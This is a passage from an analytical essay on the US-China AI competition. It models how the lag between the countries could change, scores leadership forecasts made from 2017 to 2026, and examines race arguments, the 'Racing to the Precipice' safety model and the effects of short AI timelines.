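where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With L at 7 and s at 4, the chance after one year is Φ(−1.75), or 4%. The table also shows the results for smaller and larger yearly changes.

| Standard deviation of yearly change | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.02% | 0.7% | 13% |
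| 4 months | 4% | 11% | 29% |
| 8 months | 19% | 27% | 39% |

In the middle case, the United States would probably still be ahead in 2036, but an 80% range would run from a nine-month Chinese lead to a 23-month American lead. China would have a 58% chance of being ahead at some point during the ten years, twice its chance of being ahead at the end, and only a 15% chance of ending up six or more months ahead.

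The dispute over the present lag affects short forecasts much more than long ones. If the lag is two months, as DeepSeek's results implied, the chance of a reversal within a year is 31%. If it is eight months, as CAISI found, the chance is 2%. After ten years, the chances are 44% and 26%.

The standard deviation of four months is only an illustration. Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months comes from three years of data, and some of the variation reflects when companies released their models. Variation from release timing doesn't build up from year to year. If the lag keeps returning to about seven months, with a standard deviation of three months, the chance that China is ahead is about 1% on any future date, however distant. Distillation is a reason to expect this stability, because a follower that learns from the leader speeds up when the leader does. The record is too short to show whether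 the lag drifts or returns to an average, and that matters more to a ten-year forecast than whether the lag today is six months or eight.

Even a slight trend would change the result. The ten-year chance of a reversal would rise from 29% to 59% if the lag shrank by an average of one month a year, and fall to 9% if it grew by the same amount. Three years of data are too few to detect a trend that small, because the lag has moved by several months at a time.

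The model also assumes that large changes are rare and that each year's change is independent of the last. But a decision to sell advanced chips to China, or a war that stopped chip production in Taiwan, could move the lag by many months at once and keep it moving in the same direction for years.

The model would also fail if AI sped up its own development. Huxiu reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If AI systems make research much faster, the leader could gain more during its seven-month lead than it used to gain in two years. The lag might then stay the same in months while the gap in ability widened. If the extra ability also helped the leader improve faster than its rival, the lag would grow and the 29% estimate would be too high. If the new methods leaked or Chinese companies automated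 their own research soon afterwards, the lag could instead shrink quickly.

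## Predictions about AI leadership made since 2017 and how they have fared

Officials, investors and researchers were predicting which country would lead in AI years before ChatGPT appeared. Most of the best-known predictions have now reached their target dates, and the others can be compared with events so far.

### China's plan and Eric Schmidt's timetable

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for AI. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed for Chinese AI as a whole to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, for "some technologies and applications" to lead the world by 2025, and for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also aimed for the core AI industry to reach 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

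The 2020 target is too vague to score. OpenAI released GPT-3 that year and Chinese developers had nothing comparable until 2021, but Chinese companies were already among the best at recognising faces. The 2025 target was easy to meet, since the State Council claimed in the same document that China already led the world in speech and image recognition. The industry targets are less precise than they look because Chinese officials decide which companies count as AI companies. Those officials estimated the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, above even the 2030 industry target. The broader 2030 target remains open. China might already have met it as measured by research papers, but not as measured by which country has the best models.

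The plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and the shortage of chips turned out to matter a great deal.

Readers soon turned the plan into a bolder forecast. The headline of Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) put the main goal five years too early. That November Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, summarised the plan from memory at a conference in Washington. China would catch up by 2020, he said, and "By 2025 they will be better than us" (CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017)). His summary left out the plan's qualifier "some". Schmidt made clear that he was describing the Chinese government's plan, but the headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*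 (2017) presented it as his own prediction.

Schmidt's actual forecast was milder. When an audience member asked how probable it was that the United States would still be dominant in five years, he gave no probability. He assumed that the American lead would last that long but that China would catch up very quickly, so that "in five years we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly". He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. He was impressed by Chinese programmers' results in coding contests and worried that the United States was cutting research budgets and turning away foreign scientists.

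The five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baidu, the Chinese search company, launched a rival chatbot four months later using only prerecorded examples. The two countries were therefore not level in language models, though they were close in highly cited research. Schmidt was right that China would not have passed the United States. But the rest of his forecast could not be proved wrong because he said "possibly", even though he had been asked for a number. His worry about immigration was also justified. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though the country has so far kept its lead in models.

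### Kai-Fu Lee on data and implementation

The most detailed argument for a Chinese lead came from Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who had run Google's business in China before becoming an investor there. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. As Fortune (2018) summarised it, the main breakthroughs had been made, so competent engineers could now do what had once required geniuses. Lee told a conference that November that the race was to implement AI faster and better, not to invent it (Barrett, 2018, *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race*).

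If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most data. Lee's slides, posted by NYU Tandon School of Engineering (2020), show this as a loop in which more data makes a product more accurate, which attracts more users, who bring in more revenue and generate more data. The company spends the revenue on scientists and machines. One slide reads "Big Market = Big Data = Best AI". Lee expected the loop to run faster in China, which had over 800 million internet users who did more of their daily business by phone than Americans did.

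Lee gave varying estimates of how long the United States would lead in business AI, such as software for banks and insurers. In June 2018 he told the McKinsey Global Institute that the lead was substantial and would last "probably for five years or longer". But NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*, an account of a talk promoting the book, reports him predicting that China could overtake the United States in as few as two years. The reporter may be partly responsible for the shorter estimate. Only the longer estimate proved correct. By October 2025 Lee expected the United States to lead in business adoption, because Chinese companies were not in the habit of paying for software subscriptions (VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*).

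Lee's theory fit the AI of 2018. Face recognition improves with more labelled faces, and Chinese researchers became especially strong in computer vision and its use in surveillance. But language models learn mainly from text that companies in any country can collect from the web, and large amounts of food-delivery data do little to help a model write software. The age of discovery had not ended either. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, more than a year before Lee's book.

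Lee also had money at stake. His slides listed five companies in his firm's portfolio, together worth $23 billion, all of which would benefit if investors believed that China was about to win. His argument could still be right, but an investor in American start-ups might have weighed the same facts differently.

Jeffrey Ding disagreed with Lee at the time. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported that Ding thought people were exaggerating China's strength in AI. An article in China Leadership Monitor later argued that observers overrated China's challenge because they concentrated on innovation. On this view, China was weaker at using AI than at inventing it, the opposite of what Lee had expected. This fits what Lee said about business software in 2025 better than his earlier expectation does.

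### The Allen Institute's straight line

In March 2019, Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, made a forecast that is much easier to score. Their paper, *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, ranked more than two million AI papers by how often other researchers had cited them. China had published more AI papers than the United States every year since 2006, so the open question was about quality. America's share of the most-cited 10% had fallen from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's had risen to 26.5%.

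Cady and Etzioni fitted a straight line to each country's last five years of data and extended the lines until they crossed. They predicted that China would pass the United States in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, in the top 10% in early 2020 and in the top 1% in 2025. This kind of extrapolation failed badly for economic growth. Lee, the best-known optimist about China, thought China would take longer (TechNode's *China may overtake the US with the best AI research*, 2019).

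The forecast did well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China matched the United States in the most-cited 5% of AI papers in 2019. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* used a different database and found China ahead in the top 10% by 2022. The year China overtook the United States depends on which papers count as AI and how researchers assign them to countries. Cady and Etzioni, for example, counted any institution with a web address ending in .com or .edu as American.

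Nobody can yet properly score the Allen Institute's forecast for the top 1% of papers. In late 2021, 78 people forecast that year's ratio of Chinese to American papers in the top 1% for the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2021). They put about half of the probability on a ratio between 0.8 and 1, and the actual ratio was 0.92. China therefore needed to gain only about 9% on the United States over the next four years for the Allen Institute's forecast to come true. But the RAND Forecasting Initiative cancelled its question about the 2022 ratio because the dataset was no longer available, and papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations.

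Stanford HAI's count of the 100 most-cited papers is far more selective than a count of the top 1%, since 100 papers were about 0.04% of the AI papers published in 2024. The United States had 64 of the top 100 in 2021 and 46 in 2024, and its lead over China shrank from 31 papers to five. If the lead kept shrinking at that rate, China would pass the United States in 2025, the year Cady and Etzioni predicted it would do so in the top 1%. Their forecast was probably right, or wrong by only a year or two.

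These forecasts succeeded partly because a country's output of good papers changes slowly. It depends on how many researchers the country has trained, and China had been expanding its universities for two decades. The gap was also small in 2018 and the main predicted dates were close, so the trend didn't have to last long.

### American warnings in 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, published its *Final Report* in March 2021. The report states that China has "the might, talent, and ambition" to pass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". In their *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, the commission's leaders added that China was already a peer in many areas and ahead in some applications.

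This forecast comes due in 2031, but it's unclear how anyone will score it because the commission did not define leadership, give a probability or specify which trends had to change. Having the might to lead also doesn't make a country likely to do so. Axios' headline, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), made the claim much firmer, as other outlets' headlines had done with China's plan and Schmidt's speech. A policymaker who read only headlines would have seen three forecasts that were more confident than their sources.

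Schmidt chaired the commission, so its warning was not independent of his earlier one. The commission's members also included senior figures from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, which sell computing services to the government. As with the alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project, people who stood to gain from higher spending helped write the warning. They also knew the technology well, and a competent panel would have been hard to assemble without them.

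Seven months later Nicolas Chaillan went much further. He had just resigned as the Pentagon's first chief software officer in protest at how slowly the armed forces were adopting new technology. He told the *Financial Times* that the United States had no chance of competing with China in 15 to 20 years and that it was "already a done deal" (The Express Tribune's *China has won AI battle with US, Pentagon's ex-software chief says*). The Next Web's *China is nowhere near winning the AI race* (2021) rejected his claim within days.

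It is too early to judge Chaillan's forecast if he meant that China would be ahead by about 2036 to 2041, but he was wrong if he meant that the contest was already over in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next year, and American companies have made the strongest models for most or all of the time since. Chaillan had seen real problems in the Pentagon's bureaucracy, but the Pentagon builds few AI models, and its procurement rules were weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google could do.

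### Predictions that China would stay behind

By 2023, American success with language models had led some analysts to predict the opposite. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May that regulation might slow American companies and let China or another country move faster. Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied the next month in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. They argued that Chinese language models were "years, not months" behind and that China was not about to surge ahead, so the United States could regulate without losing its lead.

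Toner, Xiao and Ding had good evidence that China was behind. Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years. WuDao 2.0, a Chinese system from 2021, had impressed journalists because it had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. Chinese laboratories mostly adapted foreign research, so their progress would probably slow if that research slowed. They also depended on foreign chips. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia's chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. Censorship rules also made it risky to release a chatbot that might discuss a forbidden subject.

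The size of the gap was their weakest claim. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by no more than 14 months since 2023. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known model of this kind. According to State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, R1 beat o1 by less than one percentage point on each of two mathematics tests and a programming test. Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value within a week of R1's release. Later Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have stayed within months of the best American ones.

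But the essay's main conclusion has held up. China did not surge ahead, and Chinese companies still depend on foreign chips and learn a lot from American models. The essay also warned that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". Its error was to treat following the leader as a sign of weakness, because a company that knows a method works can copy it for much less than it cost to discover.

Censorship was a smaller obstacle than Toner, Xiao and Ding expected. In *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), the American security company Recorded Future found that censorship rules slowed products meant for the public but were unlikely to hold back research on the most advanced models. Its analysts compared the two countries on funding, regulation, talent, diffusion, model performance and computing capacity. China did not clearly lead in any of these, so the analysts judged it unlikely to "sustainably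 surpass" the United States by 2030. They expected it to be a close second, with Chinese models ahead at times or in some fields.

That forecast is still open but consistent with events so far. The word "sustainably" makes it better than most because it excludes a lead that lasts only a few weeks. But "unlikely" is vague. Under the standard that US intelligence agencies use, it means a probability of 20 to 45%, which would give China a substantial chance of succeeding. The analysts also estimated a lag of three to six months and thought it was shrinking. Estimates for 2026 mostly range from about four to eight months, so the lag has not clearly shrunk.

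### A leaderboard prediction that came true on paper

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions each autumn and grades them a year later. In 2025 it predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this prediction as correct because Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web development ranking in July 2026.

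Before grading the prediction, however, the State of AI Report had published a stricter test, which required a Chinese model to lead on broad ability, not just in a narrow category, and to stay ahead after routine updates. Kimi K3 led in one category, so the prediction failed that test, and the graders acknowledge that the lead was not overall or lasting. The original wording required only "a major leaderboard", so both verdicts are defensible, but the choice between them determines whether readers are told that China has overtaken the United States.

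Sources disagree even about the starting point. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, which would nearly have fulfilled the prediction eight months before it was made. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), summarising the same research, puts R1 0.4% behind.

The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting only full hits, 48% succeeded. The record shows how often forecasts can fail within a year, even when the forecasters follow the field closely, and ten-year forecasts have more time to go wrong. It doesn't show that the forecasters were overconfident, because they chose bold predictions and gave no probabilities.

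### What the forecasters missed

Almost nobody writing about national leadership between 2017 and 2021 expected language models to become the main area of competition. By 2019 China had matched the United States in highly cited papers, but CSET found that Chinese work was concentrated in computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses. American researchers had a disproportionate share of the leading papers on transformers and on deep reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. A forecaster who knew only the paper totals would have called the two countries equal just as the United States was pulling ahead in the part of the field that was about to matter most.

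They also underestimated the importance of compute. When an interviewer asked Schmidt in 2017 what gave one company an edge over another, he talked about skilled people and data. The 2021 commission took chips seriously, but it mainly wanted the government to spend more on research, including $32 billion a year for non-military AI by 2026. It thought an American lead would require public money, but private companies paid for that lead. Recorded Future estimated that the federal government budgeted only about $7 billion for civilian AI and related computing research in 2025, and expected American investment in AI infrastructure to exceed $320 billion that year, ten times what the commission had asked for.

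The State of AI Report predicted the fight over chips but got the date wrong. In 2018 it said that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China within a year, and in 2019 it graded this prediction a miss. In 2020 the United States stopped TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, and broader controls followed two years later. Someone who used the prediction to plan for 2025 would still have been well prepared.

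Forecasters from 2017 to 2021 also assumed that each country would keep its best models for itself or sell them. Instead, Chinese companies released many of theirs for anyone to download, which Recorded Future thinks probably helps China spread its models more widely than the United States can spread closed ones. The State Council had listed open-source sharing among the principles of its 2017 plan, but Americans who gave warnings at the time paid little attention to it. Because of these releases, a country can now be second in ability but first in the number of developers building on its models, and a forecast that names only one leader doesn't describe that outcome.

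### Export controls and forecasts that change the outcome

The 2021 commission recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and coordinate with allies to restrict exports of the machines that make them. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible". He spoke at a conference held by an organisation that Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips and advanced chip-making equipment to China.

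The forecast was one of several causes. Officials also cited the Chinese military's use of advanced chips, and trade tensions had been rising for years. But the people who predicted that China might take the lead also proposed measures to prevent it, and the government adopted a stronger version of one of those measures.

This makes the commission's forecast very hard to score, because it covered only a world in which trends did not change. A full forecast would also need the chance that they would change and what would happen then:

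P(China leads) = P(no change) × P(leads if no change) + P(change) × P(leads if change)

Suppose the commission privately gave China a 60% chance of leading without a change in policy and 20% with one, and thought a change 75% likely. Its overall forecast would then be 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%. If China does not lead in 2031, the 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36 and the 30% forecast gets 0.09, though both come from the same beliefs. A critic could also decline to score the 60% forecast because its condition, no change in policy, was not met.

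The forecaster can also claim success whatever happens. If China leads in 2031, the forecaster can say the warning was right, and if it doesn't, that the warning led to export controls that kept China from leading. Nobody can test the second claim, because we can't observe the same decade without export controls.

Even the direction of the export controls' effect is uncertain over ten years, because they could widen the US lead over China in 2026 and narrow it in 2036. The controls limited how much compute Chinese companies could buy, but DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits and that the United States did not ban until a year later. Recorded Future judged that the controls had almost certainly prompted the Chinese government to speed up funding for its own chip industry. By 2025, about 40% of the AI chips Huawei produced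 were usable, up from 20% a year earlier.

This problem affects some of the earlier forecasts less. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the controls, and released ChatGPT before they could have had much effect. The controls therefore cannot explain why Chinese companies were behind in late 2022, when Schmidt's five years ran out, or excuse Chaillan's claim that the contest was already over. The controls also did not restrict the publishing of papers, so the Allen Institute's forecast was tested more fairly than any later forecast about models.

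### Which claims did well

| Prediction | What it implies someone should measure | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's plan: level with the most advanced countries | Not specified | 2020 | Too vague |
| China's plan: world-leading in some technologies | The best result in a few fields | 2025 | Met, but easy |
| China's plan: the world's main centre of innovation | Not specified | 2030 | Open |
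| Schmidt: possibly level in five years | Overall strength in AI | 2022 | Nearly right on papers, wrong on language models |
| Lee: China could pass America in business AI in two years | Use of AI by companies | 2020 | Wrong |
| Lee: America leads in business AI for five years or longer | Use of AI by companies | 2023 | Right |
| Cady and Etzioni: China ahead in the top 10% of papers | Citations | 2020 | Right, to within about two years |
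| Cady and Etzioni: China ahead in the top 1% of papers | Citations | 2025 | Probably about right, not yet scored |
| US commission: China could lead if trends do not change | Not specified | 2031 | Open, and perhaps impossible to score |
| Chaillan: the contest is over | Not specified | 2021 | Wrong, if taken literally |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding: China is years behind and not about to surge ahead | Ability of language models | No date | Right about the order, wrong about the gap |
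| Recorded Future: China unlikely to pass America for good | Six areas, including models and compute | 2030 | Open, consistent so far |
| State of AI Report: a Chinese laboratory tops a major leaderboard | Rank on one leaderboard | 2026 | Right as worded, wrong by its stricter test |

Predictions about research have been the most accurate. China has kept its lead in the number of papers. According to Stanford HAI, it published 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and the United States published 7.3%, though the country of origin was unknown for 39% of papers. Forecasters could count papers, the trend had lasted for years, and no government had a quick way to stop it.

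The forecasts about overall leadership had none of these advantages. Forecasters who expected China to take the lead were too early or too vague, while those who dismissed it underestimated how closely it could follow. Recorded Future avoided both mistakes, but it wrote after R1's release, when it was easier to see that China could stay close without getting ahead.

A forecaster who simply predicted, each year from 2017 to 2021, that an American company would have the best general-purpose model five years later would have beaten most of these predictions and been right every time on the broad indexes. But those five predictions overlap and concern a single rivalry, so they are closer to one success than to five. Predicting the same American lead in highly cited papers would have failed.

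## What arguments for racing need from such forecasts

A race argument holds that a country must develop AI faster, or accept less caution, because a rival would otherwise lead. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China, as Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The ban never became law, but it would have set policy until 2035, based partly on a belief about who was likely to lead during that time.

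### Five premises and their horizons

Most race arguments combine five premises, though few writers state them all.

| Premise | What someone has to forecast | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is close or will catch up | The gap between the two countries | From now to ten years |
| Slowing down would hand over the lead | What each country would do during a delay | The length of the delay, plus the present lag |
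| The lead can be kept | How fast rivals will copy or match new models | Until the leader has used its advantage |
| The leader gains lasting power | What AI will be able to do, and what a government can do with it | Decades |
| The leader will use AI better or more safely | How future governments and companies will behave | As long as the power lasts |

All five premises involve forecasts, but the one about how the leader will behave also includes a value judgement. Two people could agree on how China and the United States would use AI and still disagree about which use was better. The uncertainties also compound, so someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives all five together only a 33% chance.

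CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints the AI Action Plan the US government published in July 2025. According to the plan, "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits, so the United States must win this race as it won the space race. The 1969 Moon landing gave the space race a clear winner, but the plan includes no comparable event or date for AI.

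In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the stronger claim that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The claim appears in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares such language with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined in 2014 as enough superiority for "complete world domination". Setting technical standards is a much smaller prize than world domination, so it would justify much less risk.

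Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more tentative in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and argued that China would have it too if it could get millions of chips. If it couldn't, he saw only a possibility that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help build better AI.

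The claim that a rival will catch up is hard to reconcile with the claim that a lead can be kept. If China can close a gap quickly, it could do so again after an American sprint, and if it can't, the United States has less need to sprint. Both claims can be true only if catching up is possible before a certain point and nearly impossible afterwards. Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect self-improving AI to bring about that change, so their arguments depend more on when such AI arrives than on which country would be ahead in 2036.

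### Whether a lead can last

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the idea of a lasting lead. He criticises what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a government should drop safety oversight now, win the race and deal with the consequences later. This makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, oversight slows companies down, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

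His main evidence is how quickly the American lead shrank. It fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on Arena, and from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024 on MMLU. These figures exaggerate the change, because Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero and MMLU had become too easy. The comparison also starts when China's lag was growing towards its record of 14 months, so some narrowing was likely anyway.

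Abiri has better evidence that any given capability soon becomes cheap. The price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in two years. Capabilities also spread when companies publish models, hackers steal secrets, and researchers take what they know to new employers.

But the leader benefits from falling costs too. Amodei argues that companies spend the savings on training more capable models. He guessed in January 2025 that better methods were cutting the compute needed for a given result about fourfold each year. Compute itself more than triples each year if it doubles every seven months. Together, these trends let a developer do about 13 times as much each year, so a country with less compute would match the leader after a delay of roughly

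delay in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(13)

With a seventh of America's compute, China would be about nine months behind, which is close to the lag testers have measured. The calculation is rough because it assumes both countries use equally good methods and devote the same share of compute to their best models. Still, it shows why a large advantage in compute may give a lead of only months. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States 11 times China's compute, and hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the same calculation, 11 times the compute gives an 11-month lead, and a 24-month lead would take about 170 times. The longer lead therefore depends on stopping distillation or on AI that speeds up its own development.

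Amodei's January 2025 forecasts had mixed success. He expected export controls to greatly widen the compute gap, and it has widened. He also expected the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models to end quickly, but at least four Chinese companies released strong ones in 2026.

A country can also lead for years without being the only one to have each new capability for long. America's lead on Epoch AI's index, for example, averages seven months. Abiri gives strong evidence that a sprint won't produce a long period of exclusive control, but he doesn't show that the United States will lose first place. He also concedes that sacrificing oversight might be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

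Opinions about the lead have changed faster than the lead itself. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Four months later, the analyst Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Wang had also changed his mind about the longer contest within a year. He used to think China was better placed to win because it had more electricity, more researchers and better-coordinated plans for using AI. He now puts more weight on the widening gap in compute, and expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. A ten-year policy should not depend on a view that a well-informed analyst can change within a year.

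### How much lead caution costs

Abiri also disputes that oversight slows companies down, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. But much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness, and a small delay matters more when the whole lead is seven months.

The effect on the lead depends on what the rule delays. If testers need two months to examine a finished model, the company releases it two months later but can keep training the next one. A year-long halt to training would use up the entire lead if the rival continued at full speed. But the rival might slow down too, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if American companies released fewer of them.

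A rival's caution can also change. China's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required every service to get a licence in advance, but the final version dropped this requirement while keeping censorship and security assessments. Abiri interprets the change as a milder Chinese form of the Regulation Sacrifice. If he is right, each government may be loosening its rules partly because it expects the other to do so.

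### Talk of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has long argued that race rhetoric is dangerous in itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned that this rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he challenged the belief that the United States and China are in such a race. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that Aschenbrenner's account of a dangerous world makes that world more likely.

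Race rhetoric can also serve the people who use it. Abiri quotes a March 2025 submission to the American government in which OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI also argued there that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American leadership, so it was using China's target as a reason for lighter regulation.

However, the rivalry also comes from China. Xi Jinping, China's leader, told officials in 2018 that the country should take the high ground in core AI technologies, and Chinese companies openly compete with American ones. OpenAI's warning could still be true despite its commercial interest. The criticism is most convincing against the claim that China's government is racing to build superintelligence, which Kyle Chan also disputed in testimony to Congress. It is less convincing against the claim that Chinese companies are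 close behind, because testers can check how close they are.

### A model in which knowing more raises the risk

Even accurate information about a rival can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how with a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

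score = c − s

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

Each team weighs a better chance of winning against a higher chance of disaster if it does win. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety:

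s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows every capability, the winner's choice depends on its margin over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

When e is 1, the leader takes as many precautions as it can while still beating a rival that takes none. It therefore takes fewer precautions when it knows its lead is smaller, and almost none when it knows it is barely ahead. The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

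| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. But when enmity is lower, as in the last row, it is safer for everyone to know every team's capabilities than for each team to know only its own. Reducing enmity also reduces the risk, and adding teams usually increases it.

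In this model, a forecast matters only if it changes what the teams believe about the gap. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6 but believes it is ahead by only 0.1. It will choose a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.6, which raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 90%. American officials who believed in a missile gap similarly underestimated their country's lead.

The same formula supports part of the race argument, because a larger lead makes the leader more careful. Anthropic likewise warns that neck-and-neck competition would push companies to release models without enough testing. This is a reason to slow a rival down, for example by restricting its access to chips, but not to drop precautions at home.

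Armstrong and colleagues use a greatly simplified model in which teams choose once and can't negotiate, and the race ends when one team wins. They suggest that agreements could let teams avoid the dangerous outcome, and note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Such agreements would require information about each side's precautions, which is different from information about its capabilities.

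Economists have since added more realistic features. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each company's research adds to a shared risk of disaster, and rivals see a company's private models only after a delay. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies how far competitors push a dangerous technology before they stop, and identifies a strategic reason for them to go too far.

### If the decisive years are 2027 and 2028

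The poor record of ten-year forecasts matters much less if the decisive events are one to three years away. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. A superhuman AI researcher here means AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

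Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project concluded that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

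The group has also moved forecasts later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years after the date in its previous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He argues that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events happen in 2027 or later.

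Short timelines make it easier to forecast who will be ahead. In the earlier illustration of a lag that changes at random, China had an 11% chance of being ahead after two years, compared with 29% after ten. If the decisive systems arrive soon, the United States would probably be leading, even without cutting corners. This weakens the premise that a rival is about to overtake it, though it makes keeping the lead more valuable.

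A small lead could also become a large one. Suppose AI makes a company's research m times as fast once the company reaches a certain level, and its rival reaches that level seven months later. By then the leader will have made 7 × m months of ordinary progress. At the present speedup of 1.7 times, that is about 12 months, and at ten times it is almost six years. The rival would still be seven months behind on the calendar, but the leader might have used that time to break into the rival's networks or develop better weapons, though building weapons in large numbers usually takes longer than that.

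Theft could undo such a lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the methods for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. A country that is racing may also have less time to protect them.

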